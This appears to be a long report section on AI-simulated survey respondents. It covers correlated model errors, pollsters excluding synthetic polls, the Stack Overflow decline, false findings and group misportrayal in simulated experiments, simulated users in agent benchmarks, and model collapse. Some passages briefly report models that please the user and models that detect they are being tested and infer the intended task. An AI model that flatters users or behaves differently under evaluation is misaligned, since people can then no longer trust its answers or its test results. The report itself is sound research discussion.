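When polls disagree, analysts often average them, because one pollster's mistakes partly cancel another's. How well this works depends on how much the mistakes have in common. If k results have errors of the same typical size s, and the correlation between any two errors is r, then

variance of the average = s² × (r + (1 − r)/k).

The typical error is the square root of this variance. If the errors are unrelated, r is 0 and the variance shrinks toward zero as k grows. Otherwise, the variance cannot fall below s² × r, however many results there are. The table shows what happens when each result is typically off by 4 percentage points.

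| Correlation between errors (r) | Typical error, average of 10 | Typical error, average of 100 | Unrelated results that would be as good as the 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.3 points | 0.4 points | 10 |
| 0.2 | 2.1 points | 1.8 points | 3.6 |
| 0.5 | 3.0 points | 2.8 points | 1.8 |
| 0.9 | 3.8 points | 3.8 points | 1.1 |

With a correlation of 0.9, ten simulations are hardly better than one, and adding ninety more makes almost no difference. The simulations would also tend to produce similar numbers, so their average could look very reliable while being almost four points off.

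Language models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that pairs of more accurate models tend to choose the same wrong answer more often when both are wrong. A model from Google and one from Writer gave the same wrong answer on more than 99% of the questions that both got wrong. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote of the 15 was right on only 84.3%. The best single model was right on 90.5%.

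Those are tests of knowledge, so they don't give a value of r for simulated opinion, where the evidence is more mixed. Morris and colleagues gained almost nothing by combining a GPT model with a Claude model. In the cybersecurity study, different models gave similar percentages for a whole group of professionals, but quite different answers when they played the same individual. Verasight's simulated Senate elections were too favorable to Republicans, while Jonaitis and colleagues' simulated House elections were apparently too favorable to Democrats. Errors may partly cancel when researchers build simulations in very different ways, but they probably won't when a dozen firms prompt the same few models with the same census records.

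FiftyPlusOne, a website that averages polls and forecasts elections, decided in 2026 not to include simulated polls. *Why 50+1 isn't collecting "synthetic polls"* (2026) gives two reasons. The first is that a poll is a way of talking to people, so even an accurate prediction of what they would say is not a poll. The second is statistical. How much a new result should change a polling average depends largely on how many people were interviewed, and the number of simulated respondents is no guide to this. A simulation's errors are also likely to resemble those of other simulations and of the polls it learned from. If pollsters then begin to use simulated data, the average could count the same old information several times.

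The policy also excludes polls that mix real and simulated respondents, such as the Public Sentiment Institute's poll, which added 114 AI agents to 373 people. That seems strict, since the 373 people did answer. FiftyPlusOne could use the human answers if a pollster published them separately.

Real polls also share errors. The 2026 Senate polling averages were too favorable to Republicans, and more polls of the same kind would not have removed that error. But each pollster interviews new people, so when voters change their minds, the polls may show it.

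Consistency over time can mislead in the same way as agreement between models. In the study of plant-based meat alternatives by Jahn and colleagues, the simplest method of generating respondents reproduced its own earlier results on 59% of checks. Building respondents one after another raised this to 75%, and starting from a diverse set of invented characters raised it to 86%, close to the 87% for real people. Yet CRC TRR 190 Coffee Break reports that average agreement with human answers stayed below 0.50 in nearly all the simulated conditions. A company that judged the three methods by their stability would have seen a large improvement, but most of it would not have reflected a better understanding of its customers.

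### Who pays for new surveys?

Suppose a new national survey costs $1 million, and 50 companies that build simulations would each gain $100,000 from up-to-date results. Together they would gain $5 million, so the survey is worth doing. But no single company would pay $1 million to gain $100,000. If the results are public, each company also has a reason to let the others pay and use the data for free. Economists call this the free-rider problem, and it is a standard argument for the public funding of surveys.

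Simulation makes the problem worse in one respect. A company with a question used to have to ask people, and some of their answers ended up in published reports that others could learn from. If the company can now get a plausible answer from a model trained on everyone else's surveys, it still benefits from those surveys but no longer contributes new human answers.

The economists Sanford Grossman and Joseph Stiglitz described a related problem in *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* (1980). In their model, traders can pay to research an asset, or save the money and look at its price, which reflects what the researchers have learned. If the price reflected everything the researchers had learned, nobody would pay for research. But then the price would reflect no research, and it would become worthwhile for someone to pay for it again. The market settles between these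 extremes, with prices informative enough to be useful but inaccurate enough for research to be profitable.

By analogy, human surveys shouldn't disappear completely. As simulations become less accurate, a fresh survey becomes more valuable, and at some point somebody should be willing to pay for one. The analogy also suggests that if simulations can cheaply copy whatever surveys find, they will remain somewhat wrong, because perfect simulations would remove the reason to collect the data that keep them accurate.

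The analogy is imperfect because a trader can profit from discovering that a share is underpriced by buying it before others notice, while someone who discovers that support for a policy is 56% rather than 50% often has no way to profit. A campaign might, but a university or a newspaper would normally publish the figure, after which every simulator could use it. Traders in the Grossman and Stiglitz model also know how informative the price is, so they can work out whether research is worth its cost, whereas a company whose simulations all give 50% doesn't know that there is an error to find.

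### The example of Stack Overflow

Something similar has already happened to another shared source of human knowledge. On the website Stack Overflow, programmers answer each other's questions publicly and for free. AI companies trained language models on its archive, and programmers then began taking their questions to chatbots, where the answers aren't added to any public archive.

PPC Land's *Stack Overflow drops to 1,442 questions in July* (2026) reports question counts from Stack Overflow's own database. Users posted about 1.34 million questions in 2022, 789,000 in 2023, 399,000 in 2024 and 109,000 in 2025, a fall of 92% in three years. OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022. In July 2026 users posted 1,442 questions, slightly more than in June but 99.3% below the peak of 207,204 in March 2014. The database leaves out deleted questions, so the true fall is probably a little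 larger.

AI is not responsible for all of the decline. Annual questions had already dropped by 39% between 2016 and 2022, and the site had a reputation for treating newcomers harshly. Poleg's *Questions Humans Still Ask* also cites a 2023 strike by the site's moderators as a reason not to blame the later decline on AI alone.

*Are Large Language Models a Threat to Digital Public Goods?* (2023) estimates that ChatGPT reduced posting on Stack Overflow by about 16% in roughly its first six months. The estimate comes from comparing Stack Overflow with similar sites whose users were less likely to turn to ChatGPT instead, including its Russian- and Chinese-language counterparts and two mathematics forums. *Programming Language Co-Usage Patterns on Stack Overflow* (2026) cites a later estimate of 25% within six months. Both estimates cover only the beginning of the collapse in posting, when the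 models were far weaker than they are now.

The kinds of questions that disappeared also point to AI as a cause. Han, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production*, used an AI model to classify a sample of questions about the programming language Python. Basic questions fell from about a third of the total before ChatGPT to 7% three years after its release, while advanced ones rose from 15% to 54%. The loss of easier questions was concentrated in topics that already had a lot of material on the site, where a model trained on that material should do best. In a reply to reports of its demise, quoted in Slashdot's *Stack Overflow* (2026), the company said that 64% of developers in its latest survey visit less often for simple questions, but that developers still come to verify AI-generated answers.

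If surveys follow the same pattern, companies will first stop asking people the routine questions in tracking surveys, which already have a long history of human answers.

But surveys differ from Stack Overflow in who decides to switch to a chatbot. Programmers post questions because they want answers, so a chatbot can replace the site for them. People usually answer surveys for the payment or to be heard, and the buyer decides to use a chatbot instead. Surveys could therefore recover as soon as buyers were willing to pay for them again, whereas Stack Overflow would have to win back volunteers.

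Models have continued to improve at programming even though the site's supply of new questions has dried up, partly because a model, or the person using it, can run a piece of code to see whether it works. But the only way to test a prediction about what people think of army rule or a new tax is to ask them. Losing new human answers could therefore do more harm in opinion research than it has in programming.

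### What could keep human data coming

Scarcity may raise the price of human data, which would encourage companies to collect more. Reddit, whose users also write for free, already earns money by licensing their posts to AI companies. PPC Land puts Reddit's data licensing revenue at $36 million in one quarter, compared with $549 million from advertising. Higher prices don't necessarily produce new data, though. Stack Overflow made a deal with OpenAI in 2024, according to Han and colleagues, and the number of questions fell by almost three quarters the following year. The site can sell its archive, but it can't easily use the money to get programmers to ask more questions. Survey firms are better placed because they pay respondents directly, so a higher price would let them recruit more.

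Companies that sell simulations may also pay for their own human panels, and they have good reason to if clients can tell an accurate simulation from an inaccurate one. FiftyPlusOne notes that Qualtrics already lets clients combine human and synthetic panels on one platform, which should make checking easier. A seller with a good panel could find the six-point error in the example above with a single survey.

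However, the data would be private, so rivals, researchers and journalists could not use them to check anything, and the seller would have little reason to publish a result that made its product look bad. A seller that used the same panel to build and test its simulation would also miss any bias in the panel, which is the same weakness as in Verasight's own comparison. Private panels could keep simulations more accurate but leave the public with less evidence of their accuracy.

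Organizations could also keep models up to date with live news. In *Do LLMs Track Public Opinion?*, Parikh, Cen and Podimata (2026) studied daily predictions of how voters would rate the candidates in the 2024 US presidential election, including some from models with internet access. All nine setups that gave usable answers about Kamala Harris overestimated how many people viewed her favorably. The middle prediction was about 60%, which was 10 to 15 points above the polls. Models with internet access were not consistently better. The errors for Donald Trump were smaller and less consistent in direction.

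The models were from 2024, and the researchers analyzed simple requests for a forecast, not simulated respondents with detailed profiles. Newer models may make better use of the news, although adding it to the prompts didn't help Morris and colleagues' simulation. When news does help, it may be partly because it reports recent polls, in which case the model's accuracy still depends partly on people continuing to conduct them.

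Records of behavior, such as a supermarket's sales data, don't have that weakness. They are human ground truth, they arrive every day, and nobody has to agree to an interview. Sales data would show a drop in demand for plant-based burgers sooner than most surveys. But they don't show whether people stopped buying because of the taste, the price or something they read, and they contain nothing about people who never bought one. For opinions on most policies, there is no such record.

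Elections provide a regular check that no simulator can avoid. Verasight's Senate forecasts, for example, leaned Republican, and anyone who builds a similar simulation can now try to correct for that. But the correction comes only every two years and applies to votes for candidates. It does little to correct simulations about zoning or health care, which can be wrong in other ways.

Sales data can reveal a simulation's errors only for products that are launched. If a company simulates reactions to 20 shampoo ideas and launches the best five, it will soon learn whether customers like those five, but not whether one of the other 15 would have outsold them all. Disappointing sales will expose the ideas the simulation overrated, while the good ideas it wrongly rejected stay hidden, so the company may respond by lowering the simulation's predictions for every idea. It could avoid this by testing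 a few randomly chosen rejected ideas on real people.

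## What does social science gain and lose?

Social science gains most from simulation when researchers use it to decide what to ask in a later study of real people. It loses mainly when they treat simulated results as findings. Several studies have demonstrated such errors, but the warnings about narrower research and corrupted archives are still predictions.

### Planning studies of people

In *Position: LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method*, Anthis, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue that simulation could help with the cost of human studies, unrepresentative samples and nonresponse. For now they recommend it for pilots and exploratory work, where finding interesting possibilities can matter more than avoiding false ones. Wider use would require progress on five problems. Simulated answers are too uniform, misrepresent some groups and tend to please the user. Models can also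 produce humanlike results through processes that aren't humanlike, and they may fail in unfamiliar settings.

The most encouraging evidence comes from Hewitt and colleagues, who used GPT-4 to simulate 70 experiments on nationally representative American samples. Cummins reports in *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models* that the predicted effects correlated at 0.85 with 476 real ones, and that GPT-4 did at least as well as human forecasters. If a researcher has 20 messages encouraging people to vote but can test only five, choosing the five by simulation seems reasonable, although ranking similar messages may be harder than telling experiments with large effects from those with small ones.

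People's answers to those five messages are as independent of the model as if the researcher had picked the messages at random. The simulation affects which messages researchers learn about, but not whether their findings are true. As with the shampoo ideas, researchers will find out whether the model underrated any of the other 15 messages only if they also test a few of those with people.

This safeguard is missing when researchers can't follow up with a human study. Anthis and colleagues suggest simulating historical counterfactuals and large policy changes. Scientific American's *Can AI Replace Human Research Participants?* describes proposals to use simulation in suicide research to avoid exposing vulnerable people to harm. Matt Hodgkinson, a council member of the Committee on Publication Ethics, called this "so incredibly risky", since unrealistic answers could mislead treatment and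 policy. Simulation has the most to offer on such questions, but its results are also hardest to check. A more modest use would be to test the wording of questions on a model first, so that fewer vulnerable people have to answer badly designed ones.

### False findings

*Can Large Language Models Replace Human Subjects?* (Cui, Li and Zhou, 2024) tested GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3 on the 156 published experiments mentioned earlier. The models reproduced 73% to 81% of the main effects (the overall effect of something the experimenters varied) and 46% to 63% of the interactions (where one effect depends on another factor). Where the human studies had found no significant effect, the models produced one in 68% to 83% of cases.

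These figures suggest that a significant result in a simulation is almost worthless as a test of a hypothesis. Suppose a researcher simulates tests of 200 hypotheses, of which half are true. With the figures most favorable to the models, 81 true and 68 false hypotheses would produce significant results, so 54% of the hypotheses with significant results would be true. With the least favorable figures, 47% would be true, compared with 50% if the researcher picked hypotheses at random.

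This calculation is too harsh because it counts every null result in people as a false hypothesis. Cui and colleagues note that simulated data may contain less noise, and a human study with too few participants can easily miss a real effect. Repeating the study with more people would test whether it had missed one.

Other explanations are less flattering. A difference is more likely to be statistically significant when respondents vary less and when there are more of them. Simulated respondents vary less than people, and a researcher can create as many as they like, so even a trivial difference can be significant. The simulated effects were also about two to three times as large as the human ones. Models may sometimes guess what an experiment is about and respond accordingly. Researchers usually hide a study's purpose from participants to prevent this, but *LLM-based Human Simulations Have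 Not Yet Been Reliable* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) cites evidence that advanced models can detect that they are being tested and even infer the intended task.

GPT-4's success in the 70 experiments is compatible with these failures. A model can rank effects roughly by size while overestimating nearly all of them and making nearly all of them significant. Researchers can therefore use simulated effects to rank ideas if they ignore the significance tests.

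The choice of experiments may have helped the models. Tsinghua University reports that the team deliberately chose experiments based on fictional scenarios because participants don't necessarily need personal experience of the situation. Published experiments may also have been in the models' training data. Gao, Burtch and colleagues (2024) tried to avoid this problem in *Take Caution in Using LLMs as Human Surrogates* by using a little-known game. Two players each request between 11 and 20 shekels and receive that amount. A player who requests exactly one shekel less than the other receives 20 more. People typically choose 17. Most of the advanced models chose 19 or 20, although models generally do well in more famous games that test the same kind of reasoning. The models could reproduce the instructions of the famous games but not of this one.

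Those models date from early 2024, and newer ones can do much better. In the headline experiment that Hoq and Weninger simulated, the AI credibility label explained about 0.3% of the variation in people's ratings, compared with 0.2% for GPT-5.2 and 16.8% for a small Llama model. All the models got the direction right, so a test of direction alone would have missed that the Llama model exaggerated the effect more than fiftyfold. Larger models also did better in *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025), which used nine laboratory experiments on business decisions. A small Qwen model failed to reproduce six of them, while the largest reproduced seven. Neither study repeats the test on null effects, which matters most here.

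Social scientists often want to know about interactions, such as whether a message that persuades Democrats backfires among Republicans, but AI simulations are still weak at reproducing them. In *Using Large Language Models to Create AI Personas for Replication* (2024), simulated participants reproduced 84 of 111 main effects from media research, but only 27% of the interactions. Interactions are also harder to replicate with people, so the difference may not be entirely due to the model.

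### Flexible choices

A researcher who simulates respondents has to choose a model, a prompt and settings, and different choices can give opposite answers. Cummins started with 85 people who had completed two questionnaires, one about whether people get what they deserve and one about gut feelings toward Black and White Americans. The correlation between the two was 0.26. Cummins then simulated these people in 252 defensible ways and got correlations from −0.40 to 0.78. One setup came very close, at 0.24, but changing only its temperature, which controls the randomness of the output, produced 0.00 or −0.18.

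Part of this is due to the small human sample. When Cummins repeatedly split the 85 people into two halves, the correlations in the two halves typically differed by 0.24. The simulations were typically off by 0.26, so they did about as well as asking about 42 people. But the setups that most often beat the human halves gave the model little or no information about the people it was simulating, so their success is poor evidence that the model can represent particular people.

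Cummins also repeated one of the studies in "Out of One, Many", which tested whether GPT-3 reproduced the pattern of links between voters' traits and opinions. In the original study, the simulated pattern correlated with the human one at 0.72. Across 53 alternative setups, the correlation ranged from 0.23 to 0.84, so a team using the same method with a different setup could have published a much more pessimistic paper.

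Even the language of the prompt can affect the results. Gao and colleagues gave the models the rules of the shekel game in English, Chinese, Spanish and German. GPT-4 reasoned less deeply in Chinese than in English. GPT-3.5 also changed its answers when told to act as a "human" or "rational" player. A researcher who prompts in Chinese and one who prompts in English could therefore report different results, even if both follow normal practice.

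Researchers who study people also have many choices, such as whom to exclude and which outcome to report, and these choices have already led to false findings in psychology. Someone who runs 20 independent analyses of an effect that doesn't exist has a 64% chance of getting at least one significant result at the 5% level (1 − 0.95²⁰). Simulation increases the temptation to keep trying, because a researcher normally collects human data once but can generate a new simulated sample in minutes and keep the one that looks best.

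Cummins recommends that researchers record their plans in advance, report results across all plausible setups, and choose a setup on one set of human answers before checking it on another. That last step requires many participants. With the 85 participants, the setup that came within 0.003 of the human correlation in one half missed it by 0.381 in the other. With 500 people, in the repeat of the voter study, the chosen setup still did well when checked. Cummins asks why a researcher who needs human answers and careful tuning wouldn't simply collect the human data. This objection is strongest for a single study and weaker for a team that can reuse a tested setup, although Cummins found that a setup's success on one task is a poor predictor of its success on another.

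It also helps if others can rerun the simulation. Stoltz, Taylor and Kumar (2026), in *Selecting Language Models for Social Science*, advise starting with small, open models, because a company can change or withdraw a proprietary one. Small models can be poor simulators, as the Llama result shows, but some large models are open too, including the Qwen model that reproduced seven of the nine business experiments.

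### Answers that fit together too well

Psychologists often measure something like job engagement by asking several related questions and adding up the answers. They check reliability, which is roughly how consistently the questions measure the same thing. In *Plausible but Not Valid*, Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026) gave profiles of real people from a survey of 263 Lithuanian employees to 37 models. The survey's 68 questions covered engagement, work performance and attitudes toward change.

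The models usually reproduced the direction of the relationships in the human data, but their answers were too orderly. The standard deviation of an individual's answers was 1.19 points on average, compared with 0.79 for a simulated person. A simple classifier could distinguish simulated samples from human ones almost perfectly. Four of the seven indirect effects tested were significant in the simulated data but not in people. An indirect effect works through something else, for instance when a better attitude toward change makes people more engaged and engagement then improves their work.

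In *Evaluating the ability of large language models to emulate personality*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues had already found a similar problem with GPT-4. When it role-played people with known personality profiles, its answers were more consistent and more neatly structured than the people's own.

Such consistency sounds like a virtue, but it can mislead a researcher who is planning a human study. Unreliable questionnaires make a correlation look weaker than it is:

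observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the first questionnaire × reliability of the second).

Suppose the true correlation is 0.40, and a simulated pilot gives both questionnaires a reliability of 0.95. The researcher expects to observe a correlation of 0.38 and recruits 52 people, enough to detect it four times out of five. But if both questionnaires have a reliability of only 0.72 among people, as the Lithuanian performance questionnaire did, the observed correlation will be about 0.29. Detecting that correlation equally often takes about 92 people, and a study with 52 will miss it almost half the time.

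Exaggerated effects do more damage, because the number of people a study needs falls with the square of the expected effect. If a real effect takes 200 people to detect, a researcher relying on a simulation that doubles it will recruit 52, and one relying on a simulation that triples it will recruit 25. A study of 52 people would detect the real effect 29% of the time, and a study of 25 would detect it 15% of the time. The researcher would probably conclude that a true hypothesis was false, and the human data would seem to support that conclusion.

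These are calculations, not observed failures, and they assume that researchers use simulated figures without adjusting them. A careful researcher could shrink the simulated effect first, as Hewitt and colleagues found necessary, or plan for the smallest effect worth knowing about. Simulation is safer for finding the likely direction of an effect than for deciding how many people to recruit.

The audit's results can be interpreted in different ways. Its best language model scored 0.81 for overall similarity to the human data, and a conventional statistical method scored 0.82. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė count this against the models. But the statistical method learned from other employees' answers to the same questions, which wouldn't exist for a new questionnaire, so a language model that comes close to it could be useful to someone designing one. The human sample was also small, so some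 of the four indirect effects may be real.

### How models portray groups

*Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten* (Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson, 2024) tested whether a model playing a member of a group sounds like a member or like an outsider's idea of one. The researchers recruited 3,200 people and covered 16 identities based on race, gender, age and disability. Some participants wrote answers as themselves, while others imitated a member of a group they didn't belong to. The researchers compared both sets of answers with those from four models.

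When asked what it is like to belong to the group, the models usually portrayed non-binary people, people with impaired vision and White people in ways that were closer to the outsiders' imitations than to members' own answers. For White people this was true in 23 of 24 comparisons. GPT-4, playing someone with impaired vision, mentioned eyesight in an answer about immigration. The researchers attribute the resemblance to outsiders' imitations to the training data. People rarely state their own identity when they write online, so text that mentions a group is often written about its members by others.

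The models also flattened groups, giving answers that were too alike. Their non-binary characters often complained that others ignored their pronouns, whereas the real participants disagreed about what being non-binary involves and didn't all use the same pronouns. Adding randomness didn't solve this, because GPT-4 began to write nonsense before its answers became as varied as people's. Replacing a label such as "Black man" with a name typical of the group often made the answers more like those of group members, but differences remained.

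The researchers got these results from models they ran in 2023, and they expected later models to have the same problems as long as developers train them mainly to predict online text. Some newer evidence is more favorable. When Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė changed only whether a simulated employee was a manager, the answers changed by about as much as real managers' answers differ from those of other staff. Changing only the gender made almost no difference. This doesn't contradict the earlier result, though, because their study used multiple-choice questions about work, which give a model few chances to sound like an outsider.

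Richer information about individuals can also help. Anthis and colleagues point out that the two-hour interviews behind Park and colleagues' twins reduced the largest gaps in accuracy between demographic groups. But researchers must first interview members of each group, including the people they find hardest to recruit.

Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson also object to simulation on moral grounds. They compare it with studies in which sighted people wore blindfolds to stand in for blind people, and with the way caretakers have spoken for autistic people. On this view, people have a claim to speak for themselves on matters that concern them, even if a model could accurately predict what they would say. The researchers still accept that simulation may be justified for pilots, or when a study would distress participants or cost too much.

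### Which questions get asked

Messeri and Crockett (2024), in *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research*, worry that when a method becomes cheap, researchers across a field will favor questions that suit it, and may then mistake those for all the questions worth asking. They call this an "illusion of exploratory breadth". Simulated respondents are good at filling in questionnaires, so a field that relied on them might neglect things people do but can't describe, or customs that take months of observation to understand.

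The best precedent is online research. Messeri and Crockett note that as online studies became popular in social science, questionnaires about people's own behavior became more common relative to direct observation, because they are easier to put online. This shift didn't require anyone to decide that observation was less valuable. In *Making Automation Work for Social Scientists*, Crockett (2026) adds that scarce public funding pushes researchers toward technology companies, and so toward questions that suit automated tools and don't offend those companies.

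*AI Tools Can Enhance, Not Threaten, Generalizability* is a reply to a later paper by the same two researchers. It accepts their criticism of models that replace participants but argues that models can also make it easier to study a wider range of people. Cross-cultural studies are expensive, and some marginalized communities resist conventional recruitment. If a model helps a team prepare a study in six countries instead of one, and the team checks the results with people in all six, the team gathers evidence from a wider range of people. The argument is weaker for historical populations, which the reply also mentions, because nobody can ask them whether the model is right.

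We don't yet know whether simulation narrows or widens research, because few social scientists use it. Stoltz and colleagues describe the use of language models in published sociology as sparse, and cite a survey in which sociologists who used AI mostly used it for help with writing and code. Researchers could test the effect by following research groups before and after they start using simulation, and counting how many of their studies observe behavior, involve fieldwork or recruit people outside the usual samples. Judging by online research, any change would be gradual and easy to miss without such a count.

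### Archives and meta-analyses

Researchers reuse each other's data for decades and combine many studies of the same question in meta-analyses. Simulated data do no harm there if they are clearly labeled, because researchers can leave them out. They can do harm when the label gets lost, for example when someone merges a file of digital twins with the human file it came from. The following is a prediction based on how simulated data behave, not on a documented case.

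A simple meta-analysis weights each study roughly in proportion to its number of participants. Suppose ten studies of 100 people each find an average correlation of 0.20, and a simulation of 1,000 respondents, not labeled as a simulation, finds 0.50. The simulated effect is two and a half times the human one, which is within the range of exaggeration Cui and colleagues observed. The simulation gets as much weight as the ten human studies combined, which raises the estimate from 0.20 to 0.35.

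Many meta-analyses use methods that give studies more equal weight when their results disagree. If all the studies had equal weight, the estimate would be about 0.23, so a single simulation would do little harm. But simulations cost little to run, and ten of them would bring the estimate back to 0.35.

Simulated studies could also undermine researchers' checks for unreliable results. One common check compares small studies with large ones, on the assumption that large studies are closer to the truth. An enormous simulated sample with little variation would look like the most reliable study in the set and make the human studies that disagreed with it look wrong.

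Unlabeled simulations in an archive could also make later simulations look more accurate than they are, just as contaminated panel data can.

Simulated data may still be identifiable after the label is lost. The classifier in the Lithuanian audit identified it almost perfectly, but it had real answers to the same questionnaire for comparison, and nobody had tried to disguise the simulated ones. It also needed each respondent's individual answers. Meta-analysts often have only the averages and correlations printed in a paper, and a correlation of 0.50 looks the same whether it came from people or a model.

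## What happens to AI models trained on simulated people?

Developers of language models train on trillions of words and often can't tell whether a person or a model wrote them, so they can't exclude simulated answers as easily as researchers can leave a labeled simulation out of a meta-analysis. As AI output makes up more of this text, later models could learn less about how people differ and how their opinions change. Keeping old human text and checking AI output on subjects like programming can probably prevent the complete breakdown that some early warnings described, but neither helps much with opinions.

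### Where human data enter a model

*Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (Ziems, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes the human sources used at each stage of training. A model first learns to predict the next word in a huge collection of web pages, books and computer code. Developers then train it on example requests paired with good answers. Next, they collect preference ratings, typically by having a person read two answers to the same request and pick the better one. The model learns to write answers that people would pick. Developers also test assistants, and increasingly train them, in conversations with users.

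*The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan et al., 2026) estimates that about 24% of crawlable web pages contained text written or edited by AI in August 2026. The estimate comes from running AI detectors on 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl, a web archive that many developers train models on, and correcting for the detectors' mistakes, partly by checking how often they flagged pages from before 2022. The share has been rising by 8.1 percentage points a year since early 2025, up from 4.6 points a year over the previous two years.

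The quarter of pages counted as containing AI text includes those that a person wrote and a chatbot only edited, so it doesn't measure how much human opinion has vanished from the web. Developers also discard many low-quality pages before training. But nearly four-fifths of the increase came from sites that few important sites link to, mostly those of small businesses, local organizations and individuals. In the least-connected group, 27.5% of pages contained AI text, compared with 11.6% in the best-connected one, which includes Wikimedia and the European Union.

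The example requests and answers used to train AI models were partly synthetic from early on. The software company Databricks used 15,000 examples that people had written from scratch, while Stanford trained its Alpaca model on answers generated by GPT-3.5. Ziems and colleagues report that the use of synthetic examples is spreading.

Human preference ratings often came from very few people. Peking University hired 28 annotators for one dataset, and Anthropic trained a small group of contractors for another. Some developers now have a model do the rating. In Anthropic's "constitutional AI", a model judges its own answers against written principles and then rewrites the answers. Ziems and colleagues point out that this moves decisions from the raters to the people who write the principles and prompt the model. Replacing 28 annotators removes little evidence about the public, much less than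 replacing a large and varied group would.

### Simulated customers

Developers test customer-service assistants on τ-bench, a set of tasks such as changing a flight or returning a purchase, in which a language model plays the customer. *UserProxyBench* (2026) notes that developers are now starting to train assistants with simulated users too, so that an assistant learns by trial and error from conversations with another model.

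In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people play the customer on 165 of these tasks and compared them with 31 customer simulators. The people and the simulators dealt with the same assistant, which ran on GPT-5.2. The assistant succeeded in 63.6% of its conversations with people. It did better with most of the general-purpose simulators, reaching 77.8% with the easiest.

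The simulated customers were more cooperative than real people. GPT-4o was polite in 49% of its messages, compared with 15% for people. Only 1% of its messages were short, compared with 29% of people's. Simulators tended to give a name, email address and order number all at once, while people left some details out. People were also quicker to blame the assistant.

*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated users with people recruited in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria on τ-bench's shopping tasks. The assistant did better with simulated users than with real people on moderately difficult tasks, but worse on hard ones. Simulated users were the worst substitutes for speakers of African American Vernacular English and Indian English.

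Models also rate conversations differently from people. In the study by Zhou and colleagues, GPT-5.1 rated the assistant as much more humanlike than people did. It also gave higher ratings for willingness to use the assistant again, but slightly lower ones for task success. Training an assistant on such ratings would do little to make it less robotic. τ-bench's automatic score could not replace human ratings either. It only checks whether the company's database ends up in the expected state, and people judged 70.6% of the conversations it marked as failures to be successful.

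These studies tested assistants but did not train them, so they don't show directly that training with simulated customers does harm. The participants were also playing a role, with no flight or refund of their own at stake. Still, training reinforces whatever works during practice, so an assistant that practices only with patient, well-organized customers will probably be less prepared for impatient or disorganized ones.

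### HumanLM

One remedy is to build better simulated users. Researchers at Stanford spent about a month trying to do this with synthetic data before they developed HumanLM, a user simulator trained on real responses. In *Is Synthetic Data Good Enough to Train User Simulators?*, Wu and Khatua describe training one model on 10,000 synthetic user responses and another on about 10,000 real ones, with the same algorithm and computing power. The reward, which measured how similar in meaning a model's response was to the one in the data, rose steadily on the synthetic responses but barely changed on the real ones.

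To find out why, they measured how well Qwen3-8B, a model that had seen neither set, could predict the responses. It predicted GPT-4o-mini's responses about as well as its own, while human responses covered a much wider and less predictable range. One of the prompts was a Reddit post asking whether politics and social media were ruining people's lives. The models' responses agreed or disagreed for much the same reasons each time. Some real users mocked the post, and one objected that many people don't have the option of ignoring politics.

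A developer who saw only the synthetic results would have thought the method worked, but the model was mostly learning to write like other models. The flat result on real data is harder to interpret, because a single person's reply to a post is partly unpredictable and even an excellent simulator would often fail to match it. Wu and Khatua also don't report how well the model trained on synthetic responses predicts real ones, which would be the most direct test. They limit their conclusion to their own case and think that using more varied prompts, or starting with a small amount of real data, might make synthetic data more useful.

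Real data alone weren't enough. *HumanLM* (2026) reports better results from rewarding the model for matching the psychological state behind a response than from having it imitate the response. That improvement may not carry over to other tasks. In the study by Zhou and colleagues, a version of HumanLM scored only 46.9 out of 100 for resemblance to human customers, compared with 76.0 for the best simulator and 92.7 for people compared with other people. The assistant also succeeded less often with this simulator than with people. Zhou and colleagues attribute that to the simulator's difficulty following complicated role-play instructions, not to more realistic behavior.

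### How model collapse works

One round of training on AI output may do limited damage. But the new model's output can enter the training data of the next model, whose output can enter the data of the one after that. Model collapse is the loss of variety and accuracy that can result from repeating this. The basic mechanism doesn't require a language model:

1. Measure an attitude among 100 people, drawn at random from a population in which it follows a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve.
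2. Fit a normal distribution to the 100 values by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the mean and variance that make those values most probable.
3. Draw 100 simulated people from the fitted distribution and discard the earlier values.
4. Fit a new distribution to the simulated people, and keep going.

The values in a sample lie slightly closer to their own mean than to the true mean. The fitted variance is therefore a little too small on average, by a factor of (n − 1)/n, or 0.99 for a sample of 100:

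expected variance after t rounds = 0.99ᵗ × original variance.

After 100 rounds, 37% of the variance is left on average. A typical run ends with less, because a few runs with unusually high variance raise the average.

| Rounds | Variance left, average of all runs | Variance left, typical run |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 82% |
| 50 | 61% | 36% |
| 100 | 37% | 13% |

The most unusual people disappear first. In the original population, 4.6% of people are more than two standard deviations from the mean. If the variance fell to 37% of its original value and the mean stayed the same, only about 0.1% would be that far from the mean. But the mean also drifts, because each round inherits the previous round's error. After 100 rounds, it is typically about 0.8 of the original standard deviation from the true mean.

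Statisticians usually correct the variance by dividing by 99 instead of 100, which keeps its average across runs at the original level but doesn't prevent collapse. In a typical run, the variance still falls to about 36% of that level after 100 rounds and eventually approaches zero. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) warns that an average over many runs can hide this. That matters because language models will have only one history, or a handful, not thousands to average over.

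Answers that fall into categories can disappear altogether. An opinion held by three people in a sample of 100 has a 5% chance of being absent from the next sample, and somewhat more than a 50% chance of disappearing within ten rounds of sampling. Once it is gone, it can't come back, because each new sample contains only opinions from the one before.

*Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally, 2024) shows that the number of training rounds before collapse grows roughly in proportion to the sample size. With a million values per round, the expected variance would fall by only about 0.01% in 100 rounds. Common opinions in a huge collection of text are therefore safe from this kind of random loss for a long time, but an opinion that appears only five times could be lost early.

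### Replacing human data or adding to it

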